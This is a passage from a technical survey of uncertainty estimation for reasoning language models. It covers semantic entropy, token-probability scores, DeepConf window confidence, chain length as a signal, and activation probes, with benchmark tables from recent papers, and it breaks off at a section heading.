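Farquhar and colleagues report a grouping error on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. They point out that the distinction between a year and a full date would matter for some questions.

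Accepting entailment in one direction would merge the year with the date, but it would also let a vague answer link two answers that contradict each other. "In the late 1990s" follows from both "in 1998" and "in 1999", so a program that adds an answer to a group whenever it matches any member could put 1998 and 1999 together.

A missed merge raises the entropy and may send a good answer for unnecessary review, while a wrong merge hides real disagreement. If the entailment model treated 42 and 36 as equivalent, the 6–3–1 split would become 9–1 and the entropy would drop from 0.90 to 0.33. Wrong merges are more dangerous in a system that acts on low-entropy answers without review, so it makes sense to check the low-entropy groups by hand first.

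Longer answers can agree in part. If two chains recommended the same drug at different doses, mutual entailment would treat their answers as different. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long answers into single claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model generated questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes several extra model calls per claim.

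Grouping itself takes less compute. Comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes 90 checks for ten answers and 1,560 for forty. A program can avoid most of these by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group, which takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree. This shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. An entailment model's judgments may break this rule, and the groups then depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

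Merging identical strings first further reduces the number of checks. If all ten answers were plain numerals, only 42, 36 and 40 would be left to compare. For a reasoning model, checks by a small classifier take little compute compared with sampling ten chains of thousands of tokens each. Avoiding this repeated sampling is one reason to train probes that predict semantic entropy from a single run.

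### Results with and without reasoning

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and model, sampling ten answers per question. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which date from 2023 and answered in about a sentence. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, so the grouping added about 0.10. A classifier trained on the models' activations reached 0.687. Prompting the model to judge whether its own answer is true reached 0.698, but this method improved with model size, and the researchers suggested it might become more competitive in very capable models.

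*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on newer models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The table gives the AUROC of four of them on GSM8K when the models wrote out their reasoning. Semantic density scores a single answer by how much of the model's other sampled output is close to it in meaning. The number of groups is a simple count that ignores the size of each group.

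| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Semantic density | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy did as well as stated confidence for Qwen3-4B and much better for the other three models. The number of groups did better than either by at least 0.06 for every model, which is odd because it discards information that entropy uses. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the number of groups did better than semantic entropy by only 0.02 to 0.04.

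Ou and colleagues use the weighted version of semantic entropy, so the sequence-probability weights may be causing the gap. The gap on GSM8K disappeared for both Qwen3 models when they answered without reasoning, as we would expect if the weights were the cause. But the two Llama models still had a gap of 0.08 to 0.09 without reasoning, so the weights can't be the only cause. Ou and colleagues don't test the cause or specify whether the groups contained final answers or whole responses. The benchmark did not isolate count-based entropy over final answers, so these figures don't show how well that method works.

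Deg and EigV, two methods that use graded similarity between answers instead of sorting them into strict groups, had the best average ranks in the benchmark. On GSM8K with reasoning, their AUROC for the Qwen3 models was 0.87 to 0.88. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, semantic entropy with reasoning had an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.50, no better than chance. Two programs can do the same job with very different text, and an entailment model trained on prose is poor at recognizing when they do. Running the programs on the same inputs and grouping them by output would be a more natural test of equivalence.

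Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether stated confidence can match semantic entropy if the model first reasons for long enough. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 questions from five benchmarks, nearly all on facts or mathematics. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers without reasoning, had GPT-4o mini group them, and took the largest group as the model's answer. For stated confidence, they used one run and controlled the length of its reasoning chain. If the model stopped too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

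| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no chain | 15–16 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, short chain | 222–223 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 177–241 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

When both methods used a similar number of tokens, semantic entropy performed slightly better than stated confidence on factual questions and much better on mathematics. Stated confidence nearly matched it on mathematics once the chain reached about 3,500 tokens. Over all 270 questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 without a chain to between 0.85 and 0.88 with the longest chains, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy.

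However, the two methods were tested on different answers. Semantic entropy was tested on a model that answered without reasoning and got only a quarter of the mathematics questions right. Stated confidence was tested on the same model after it had reasoned, when it was right more than twice as often. The experiment shows that stated confidence after one long chain can predict errors in that chain's answer about as well as semantic entropy across ten quick answers can predict errors in the quick answers. It doesn't compare one long chain with ten long chains, which is the choice a user of a reasoning model faces.

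Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty, and that its stated confidence largely summarizes the alternatives it wrote down while reasoning. To test this, they gave the chains to GPT-4o mini, which listed the candidate answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. The entropy of that prediction, a kind of semantic entropy within a single chain, had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. But the two scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so they are not interchangeable. The prompt also told GPT-4o mini to add the correct answer to its list of candidates, so part of its success may have come from its own knowledge of the subject.

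## Reading confidence from token probabilities

Unlike vote share and semantic entropy, which need several chains, token probabilities are available from a single chain because the model computes them to generate text. In practice, they are mainly an option for users of open-weight models. Each probability measures how predictable a token was, given all the text before it. When a reasoning model writes its final answer, that text includes its reasoning, which has usually reached the answer already.

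### Scores from one chain

Let y₁, …, y_m be the tokens of the final answer that follows the reasoning r. The answer-token probability is their joint probability,

Π_j p(y_j | x, r, y₁, …, y_{j−1}).

If the answer has only one spelling, the product of its token probabilities equals p(a | r, x), the chance that the model gives the answer a after receiving the prompt x and writing the reasoning chain r. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so some methods use the geometric or arithmetic mean of the token probabilities instead. For a one-token answer, such as a multiple-choice letter, the product and both means are equal.

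The two means can also cover every token of the chain, including the reasoning. If p_i is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, then

arithmetic mean = (1/n) Σ_i p_i

geometric mean = exp[(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i].

An unlikely token lowers the geometric mean of a chain's token probabilities more than the arithmetic mean. With nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.05, the arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.73. But with 999 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.05, both are about 0.99, so either mean can be high even when a long chain contains a doubtful step. Both means also fall when the model is unsure about wording that doesn't affect the answer, such as when it gives "so" and "therefore" equal probability.

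### How much of the uncertainty one chain shows

As the example of the ambiguous question showed, one chain's answer-token probability leaves out what the model would have answered after different reasoning. Information theory gives the exact size of the missing part. For any reasoning text r and answer a,

−ln p(a | x) = −ln p(a | r, x) + ln [p(a | r, x) / p(a | x)],

because the terms with p(a | r, x) cancel. Now average both sides over all the chains that the model could write, weighting each by its probability. With R for the random reasoning text and A for the random answer, this gives

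H(A | x) = H(A | R, x) + I(A; R | x).

H(A | x) is the total entropy of the answers, which we estimated earlier from the votes. H(A | R, x) is the average uncertainty that remains once the model has written its reasoning. The mutual information I(A; R | x) measures how much the answer depends on which reasoning the model writes. It is never negative, so H(A | R, x) can't exceed H(A | x).

Take the question where ten chains split 6–3–1 between 42, 36 and 40. Suppose that 60%, 30% and 10% of all possible chains lead to these answers, and that each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other two 0.005 each. Then

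H(A | R, x) = −0.99 ln 0.99 − 2 × 0.005 ln 0.005 ≈ 0.06 nats,

while the total is about 0.90. The remaining 0.84 nats, or 93% of the uncertainty, is in I(A; R | x). The answer tokens of one chain contain no information about that part, because it depends on what the other chains would conclude. A chain that ends in 40 looks just as certain as one that ends in 42.

When a model answers without reasoning, its answer-token probabilities reflect all of the uncertainty in its answers. We therefore expect reasoning to make these probabilities less useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong, and to make agreement between samples more useful.

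Some papers use the same equation with the model's parameters in place of the reasoning text. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to what the model hasn't learned from its training data. This differs from the quantity calculated with the reasoning text, because a model with fixed parameters can still write ten chains that disagree.

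### Averaging the answer probabilities over several chains

Sampling more chains recovers the missing part, and one could then average the answer probabilities instead of counting votes:

p̄(a) = (1/K) Σ_k p(a | r_k, x).

For the ten chains above, the average probability of 42 is (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.005) / 10 = 0.596, compared with a vote share of 0.6. The average is slightly more precise because it removes the randomness of drawing the answer after each chain. In this example, ten averaged probabilities are as precise as 10.3 votes. That gain hardly justifies computing the probability of every candidate answer after every chain.

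Averaging helps more when each chain ends with its probability spread across several answers. If each chain assigned a probability of 0.7 to its own answer and 0.15 to each of the other two, averaging the probabilities from ten chains would be as precise as counting about 34 votes. Finished chains from a reasoning model rarely spread their probability that widely.

Another method averages −ln p(a_k | r_k, x) over the chains, using only the answer a_k that each chain gave. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) test this method, called Monte Carlo sequence entropy, in *The Cost of Reasoning* and point out that it doesn't measure disagreement. It estimates H(A | R, x), however many chains we sample. The ten chains that split 6–3–1 would score −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and so would ten chains that all answered 42 with probability 0.99.

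### What happens when a model starts to reason

Welch and colleagues tested how reasoning affects these scores in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran four models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They also compared one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a version trained to reason. The tests covered four datasets: OK-VQA (general knowledge about a picture), MathVista (visual mathematics), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level multiple choice) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming the breed in a photograph).

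Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how much more errors fall when the lowest-scoring answers are rejected first than when answers are rejected at random, as a fraction of the gain from a perfect ordering. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random and a negative value is worse. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B, with vote shares from ten samples.

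| Dataset | Score | No reasoning | Reasoning prompt | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | Answer tokens | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| OK-VQA | Vote share | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MathVista | Answer tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| MathVista | Vote share | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Answer tokens | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Vote share | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
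| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Answer tokens | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Vote share | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, the version trained to reason answered 80.3% of questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the original model. But its answer-token probabilities were almost useless for telling which answers were right.

The other three models show the same reversal. Without reasoning, answer-token probability had a higher PRR than vote share in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. With the reasoning prompt, vote share was higher in 15 of them. The exception was Qwen3-VL-32B on OK-VQA, where vote share had a PRR of 0.346 and answer-token probability had 0.394. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because vote share measures confidence in the majority answer and answer-token probability measures confidence in a single answer, but such a consistent reversal is strong evidence.

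Two datasets don't fully fit the pattern. On the pet photographs, reasoning lowered the PRR of vote share for all four models. This task needs little reasoning, and the prompt reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2%. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the version trained to reason kept much of the answer-token signal, and its Monte Carlo sequence entropy had a PRR of 0.556, above the 0.455 for vote share. Even when H(A | R, x) is small, it may be larger on questions the model gets wrong, in which case it is still useful for detecting errors.

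### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

Welch and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The model reaches a conclusion in its reasoning before it writes its final answer, so the answer tokens become easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is right. On MathVista, they measured the probability of the eventual answer at successive points in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning and found that it rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. An equal rise wouldn't change the ranking by itself, but as the scores approach 1, the differences between those for right and wrong answers presumably become too small to distinguish from noise.

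To test the explanation, they took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning contained its final answer. They replaced every mention of that answer in the reasoning with a mask marker and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. The answers were fixed, so accuracy couldn't change, but the PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model reached on these questions without reasoning. Masking the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised the PRR only to 0.210.

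The effect was much weaker on MathVista, where masking the answer raised the PRR from 0.115 to 0.200, still far below the 0.522 without reasoning. Random masking lowered the PRR to −0.032. Mathematical reasoning can reveal an answer without stating it. For example, a chain that contains "6 × 7 =" makes 42 easy to predict even when the number is hidden. The OK-VQA chains were also very short, averaging about 49 tokens. In a chain of thousands of tokens, hiding the explicit mentions would probably leave many other clues, so masking is more useful for testing the mechanism than for correcting the score.

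Text-only models have the same problem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to use token probabilities to measure confidence, but found that this conflicted with step-by-step reasoning. A model that names option C in its reasoning then gives C an inflated probability in the answer field. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, the token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated in words. The researchers could not get usable token probabilities for OpenAI's o3 or the DeepSeek models.

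### Averaging over the whole chain

If the answer tokens are uninformative, the reasoning tokens may still help. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from both kinds of token for five models on three sets of mathematical word problems: SVAMP, GSM8K and GSMHard, which is the hardest. The table shows the results for the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-Thinking.

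| Measure | GSM8K | GSMHard | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.042 | 0.190 | 0.028 |
| ECE, answer tokens (either mean) | 0.042 | 0.190 | 0.028 |
| ECE, whole chain, arithmetic mean | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| ECE, whole chain, geometric mean | 0.018 | 0.128 | 0.033 |

The ECE of the answer-token scores equals the error rate on every dataset. This would happen if the model gave every answer a probability of almost exactly 1. The gap between average confidence and accuracy would then be the fraction of wrong answers. The low ECE of 0.028 on SVAMP therefore means only that the model makes few mistakes there.

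The arithmetic mean over the whole chain had a lower ECE than the answer-token scores in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The geometric mean usually did too, but was slightly worse for Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP. Ma and colleagues conclude that small differences in probability accumulate over the reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, they plotted the running average of the token probabilities. The average started out the same for right and wrong responses, then tended to rise for right ones and fall for wrong ones.

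The ECE figures for Qwen3-8B-Thinking are weaker evidence than they seem. Giving every answer a score of 0.955 would produce an ECE of 0.003 on GSM8K, 0.145 on GSMHard and 0.017 on SVAMP, nearly the same as using the arithmetic mean. The mean's improvement over the answer tokens could therefore come almost entirely from giving scores slightly below 1.

The Brier score also rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones. On GSMHard, it was 0.190 for the answer tokens and 0.169 for the arithmetic mean over the whole chain. Giving every answer the average of the whole-chain scores would produce a Brier score of at most 0.175, so varying the score between answers improved the Brier score by no more than about 0.006. For this model, the whole-chain mean seems to carry only a little information about which answers are right.

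Uncorrected, it is also a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Llama-3.2-3B solved only 26% of the GSMHard problems, and the arithmetic mean had an ECE of 0.636. Fitting the scores to questions with known answers can correct much of the error. The figures for another model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, may be misleading. Ma and colleagues suspect that its accuracy was low because it puts answers in a box, while their parser looked for a different marker.

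Ma and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answer-token probabilities change. Each run gave a sharply peaked distribution, but the runs differed, so the entropy of their average was higher than the average of their entropies. This is the parameter version of the decomposition. On GSMHard, the method lowered the ECE for Qwen3-8B-Thinking to 0.028. They chose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset using 100 questions with known answers, while the simple averages don't require such questions. They also kept the reasoning fixed, so the method can't detect when another chain would reach a different answer.

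### Looking at parts of a chain

A mean over the whole chain discards the order of the tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues instead described how uncertainty changes along a chain, using its average level in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. They trained a simple classifier on these features for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.49 to 0.73 for a whole-chain average of how peaked the token distributions were. The two methods tied for Qwen 3, one of the two models trained to reason.

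Features of the reasoning tokens were more useful than features of the answer, which fits the results of Ma and colleagues. But Grünefeld and colleagues generated only one chain per question, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier would pick the better of two chains on the same question.

DeepConf, introduced by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, is designed for that choice. It needs no training and gives each position t in the chain a token confidence,

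C_t = −(1/k) Σ_j ln p_t^(j),

where the sum covers the k most likely tokens at that position. It is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 20, a token at 0.98 and nineteen others sharing the remaining 0.02 give a confidence of 6.5. Twenty tokens at 0.05 each give 3.0. As *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes, this measures how peaked the distribution is, not how likely the chosen token was.

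DeepConf then averages the token confidence over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole of a long chain would hide a serious breakdown in one part. A chain's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of its window averages, or its tail confidence, which is the average over the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf keeps the highest-scoring chains and takes a vote among them, weighting each vote by the chain's score. Another version stops generating a chain if its window average falls below a threshold.

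Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 chains for each problem and repeatedly drew sets of 512 from them. Four of their results are below, as percentages of problems solved. AIME25 and HMMT25 are sets of problems from 2025 mathematics competitions.

| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Weighted by whole-chain mean | Top 10% of chains by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
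| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT25 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting the votes by mean confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of Fu and colleagues' offline tests. Keeping only the tenth of the chains with the highest confidence had larger effects, raising accuracy in some tests and lowering it in others. They attribute the losses to the model's high confidence in some wrong answers and suggest keeping 90% of the chains as a safer option. HMMT25 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's 14-point gain amounts to about four problems and GPT-OSS-120B's loss to about one.

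### An audit against chain length

A filter could raise accuracy without detecting any breakdown in the reasoning, for example by favoring short chains. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested this possibility with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using 16 chains for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, 8,000 in all.

Mallappa measured within-question AUROC, excluding chains that hit the token limit before giving an answer because they are long and always count as wrong. To see what confidence adds beyond chain length, Mallappa subtracted the part of the score predictable from the logarithm of chain length and recomputed the AUROC.

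| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

On MATH500, preferring the shortest chain did better than DeepConf's confidence score, and on GSM8K the two were about equal. With the effect of length removed, the score was no better than chance on either benchmark. The original score may still contain information, but a user who already knows the length of each chain would learn nothing more from it.

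The link with length comes partly from taking the minimum over windows. A longer chain has more windows, so it has more chances to include one with low confidence. If confidence varied independently from token to token, an average over 2,048 tokens would vary so little that this would hardly matter. In practice, confidence drifts slowly over long stretches, and averaging doesn't smooth it out.

Mallappa checked this within single chains. When the scored part of a MATH500 chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window confidence fell by 0.74 on average. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes the slow drift but keeps the same values, it fell by only 0.15. For an artificial signal with the same drift but no other structure, it fell by 1.10. Drift alone can therefore produce the whole effect, without a breakdown in the reasoning.

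Other ways of filtering the signal helped little. A shorter averaging period raised the AUROC to 0.684 on MATH500, still below the AUROC for length, and gave no gain on GSM8K. The signal fluctuated slightly more from one token to the next in wrong chains, and some of this difference remained after Mallappa controlled for length. Combining this fluctuation with length did not improve the AUROC on either benchmark.

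Filtering the chains before voting did not consistently improve accuracy either, but little improvement was possible on MATH500. The majority answer was right on 92.0% of its problems, and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect filter could have added only half a point. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, so a perfect filter could have added seven points.

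### How far the audit applies to larger models

The audit covers one small model and two benchmarks. The AUROC uses only the problems that had both right and wrong chains, 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K. The 95% interval for the length-removed score on MATH500 runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so a modest signal is still possible. Many chains were also too short for the method to work as intended. Of the answered chains, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K fitted within a single window. For these chains, the lowest window average is just the mean of the whole chain.

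Fu and colleagues obtained their gains on harder problems than the audit used, with models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. DeepSeek-8B's chains on the 2024 AIME competition averaged about 23,000 tokens, compared with 3,761 for the audit's MATH500 chains. Some of their largest gains came from tail confidence, which doesn't use a minimum, so the drift argument doesn't directly apply. Mallappa accepts that the audit doesn't show DeepConf fails in Fu and colleagues' setting.

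Larger models show some evidence of a signal. The similar token score that Zhou and colleagues tested could still rank chains within a question to some extent, although chain length may also explain part of that. Until someone repeats the length comparison on such models, it is safer not to treat windowed confidence and chain length as independent evidence. Anyone with a few hundred labelled questions and several chains for each can run the comparison on their own model.

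### Chain length as a score of its own

The length of a reasoning chain is much easier to obtain than its token probabilities, because many hosted services report token counts for billing even when they hide the reasoning. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) propose length as a confidence score, with shorter chains counting as more confident. They report that the relationship persists after adjusting for problem difficulty and for a known length bias in GRPO, a common method of training models to reason. They link this relationship to "forking" tokens, where the model spreads its probability over several possible continuations.

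Devic and colleagues also argue that training a model to reason fundamentally changes how length relates to correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. Across eight models on MATH-500, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929. The average was 0.872 for models trained to reason and 0.878 for the others, and Gemma-3-27B, which had no such training, scored highest. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction before the experiment, which makes the result more credible. They suggest that length is informative whenever a task produces chains of very different lengths.

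These values are well above the within-question figure of 0.715 in Mallappa's audit, probably because length also helps tell easy questions from hard ones. The lower figure is the better guide for choosing between chains on the same question.

Even across questions, a chain's length is only a rough guide to whether its answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) pooled results from three models and found that the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a score based on how often doubt and self-checking appear in a chain, describes length as an inconsistent signal across models.

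Length also transfers poorly between tasks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that the AUROC of length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 when a score fitted on one benchmark was applied to another, and that length was the least portable signal measured. A chain of 5,000 tokens may be unusually long for a school arithmetic problem and short for a competition problem. Changing the effort level would also shift the lengths, so a cutoff for "too long" has to come from similar questions and the same settings.

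## Training a probe on the model's internal activations

A model computes its token probabilities from thousands of internal values, called activations, which may contain information about correctness that the probabilities don't show. A probe turns the activations into a score. Training one usually requires a set of questions with known answers. After that, scoring a new question takes only one chain.

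### Fitting the probe

A language model is a stack of layers, and for every token each layer produces a list of numbers, h. Qwen3-14B, for example, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each list. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses them to minimize

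−(1/N) Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)] + ‖w‖² / C,

where y_i is 1 if chain i ended in the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The term ‖w‖² / C is called regularization. It keeps the weights small, and a smaller C makes this restriction stronger. Without it, a probe with 5,121 adjustable numbers could perfectly separate right from wrong chains in almost any training set of up to that size, even if the labels were random.

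The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand questions with known answers, using the prompt and settings planned for later use, and grade the final answers.
2. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets, keeping all chains of a question in the same set.
3. Save the activations of each chain at several layers and token positions.
4. Fit a probe for each layer, position and value of C, and choose the one that does best on the validation questions.
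5. Measure its AUROC and calibration on the test questions, and then on other datasets without refitting it.

The training and test sets have to be split by question because chains on the same question have similar activations. If a question had chains in both sets, the probe could identify the question from the activations and predict the model's success rate on it from the training set.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared probes at seven token positions in two reasoning models. Only the last token before the answer, after the reasoning has ended, gave stable results across models, datasets and temperatures. The best layers were about 60–65% of the way through the network, and layers near the output did worse on new datasets. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers found one wrong grade when they reviewed the suspicious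 cases in a sample of 200.

### What the label decides

If the labels record whether each chain was right, an ideal probe outputs the fraction of right answers among chains with the same activations. At the last token of the prompt, all chains on a question have identical activations, so the probe can only estimate the fraction of that question's chains that are right. After the reasoning, the activations differ, and the probe may be able to tell right chains from wrong ones.

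The solve rate can also be the label itself, although measuring it takes several chains per question. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used this kind of label for unfinished chains. They paused a chain and had the model write a question about its own reasoning. A probe then used the activations before and after the question to predict how often the model would reach the right answer after receiving a reply. The probe's Brier score was 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B, but these figures are hard to judge without the Brier score of a constant prediction. When a low predicted rate triggered the question and reply, the exchange harmed right chains as often as it corrected wrong ones.

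Without an answer key, one can train the probe to predict semantic entropy. Kossen, Han and colleagues (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024) saved the activations from one answer to each question, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They labelled each question as high or low entropy, choosing the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the activations. When models answered in a few words or one sentence, these probes detected wrong answers on new tasks better than probes trained on correctness did. They were less accurate than sampling ten answers. Like semantic entropy itself, they can't be expected to catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

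### Judging intermediate answers

In a long chain, a model often reaches an answer, rechecks it and tries again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the model's activations can be used to predict which of these intermediate answers are right. They split each chain where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the answer in each piece. The probe used the last layer's activations at the end of the piece. Their search for the best probe settings included small neural networks but often selected a linear probe.

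The researchers tested probes on six open-weight reasoning models, using three mathematics datasets and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The AUROC exceeded 0.9 for the 32B model on AIME, but that test had only 25 problems. The ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across models and datasets. A probe on a similar model without reasoning training did much worse on MATH.

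Zhang and colleagues also found that correctness was partly predictable before the model had written the answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. The increase is more informative than the accuracies themselves, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe was at the end. Some of the early signal could also come from question difficulty, because these results pool answers to different problems.

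The score was still useful for ending a chain early. When the model stopped at the first intermediate answer with a score above 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and kept its accuracy of 88.6%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was less accurate for the same number of tokens. These results don't rule out difficulty as the explanation, since a probe that only recognized easy questions could also save tokens by stopping sooner on them.

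### A probe for factual questions

Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B on factual questions. They trained each probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and chose its settings with TriviaQA data alone. They then tested it on 1,000 new questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from each of three other benchmarks, with ten chains per question. For comparison, they asked the model to write a confidence score from 1 to 100 after each answer. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

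| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.743 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 | 0.561 |

The probe did better than stated confidence on every benchmark. The same was true for Ministral-3-8B, whose ECE on TriviaQA was 0.247 with stated confidence and 0.023 with the probe. The stated-confidence results cover only chains with a readable number, which made up 72% of chains on NQ-open. Restricting the comparison to questions where most chains had a readable number did not change the ranking of the methods.

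Despite its low ECE on SimpleQA, the probe gave worse probabilities than a constant score equal to the model's accuracy of 0.066. The probe's Brier score was 0.076, while the constant score would have had one of 0.062. On the other three benchmarks, the probe's Brier score was well below that of a constant score. On TriviaQA, for example, it was 0.081, compared with 0.197.

Calibration on new benchmarks also depended on settings that barely affected the validation score. Forty versions of the Qwen3-14B probe had almost the same Brier score on TriviaQA validation questions, but the worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. These are still far below the ECE of stated confidence, but a user shouldn't expect an ECE of 0.014 on a new dataset.

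The probe was much weaker at comparing chains on the same question. Its within-question AUROC averaged 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Scoring each chain by the share of chains that gave the same answer did about as well, with 0.637 and 0.669. Most of the probe's overall AUROC came from separating questions the model can answer from questions it can't.

The probe was little help in selecting an answer. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 chains per question and compared the answer that had the highest probe score with the majority answer. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's choice was right on 77.8% of TriviaQA questions and the majority answer on 77.1%. On NQ-open, the majority answer was right more often, 49.2% to 45.8%. At least one of the 32 chains was right on 87.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 69.5% of the NQ-open questions, so both methods missed many right answers that were in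 the sample.

### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

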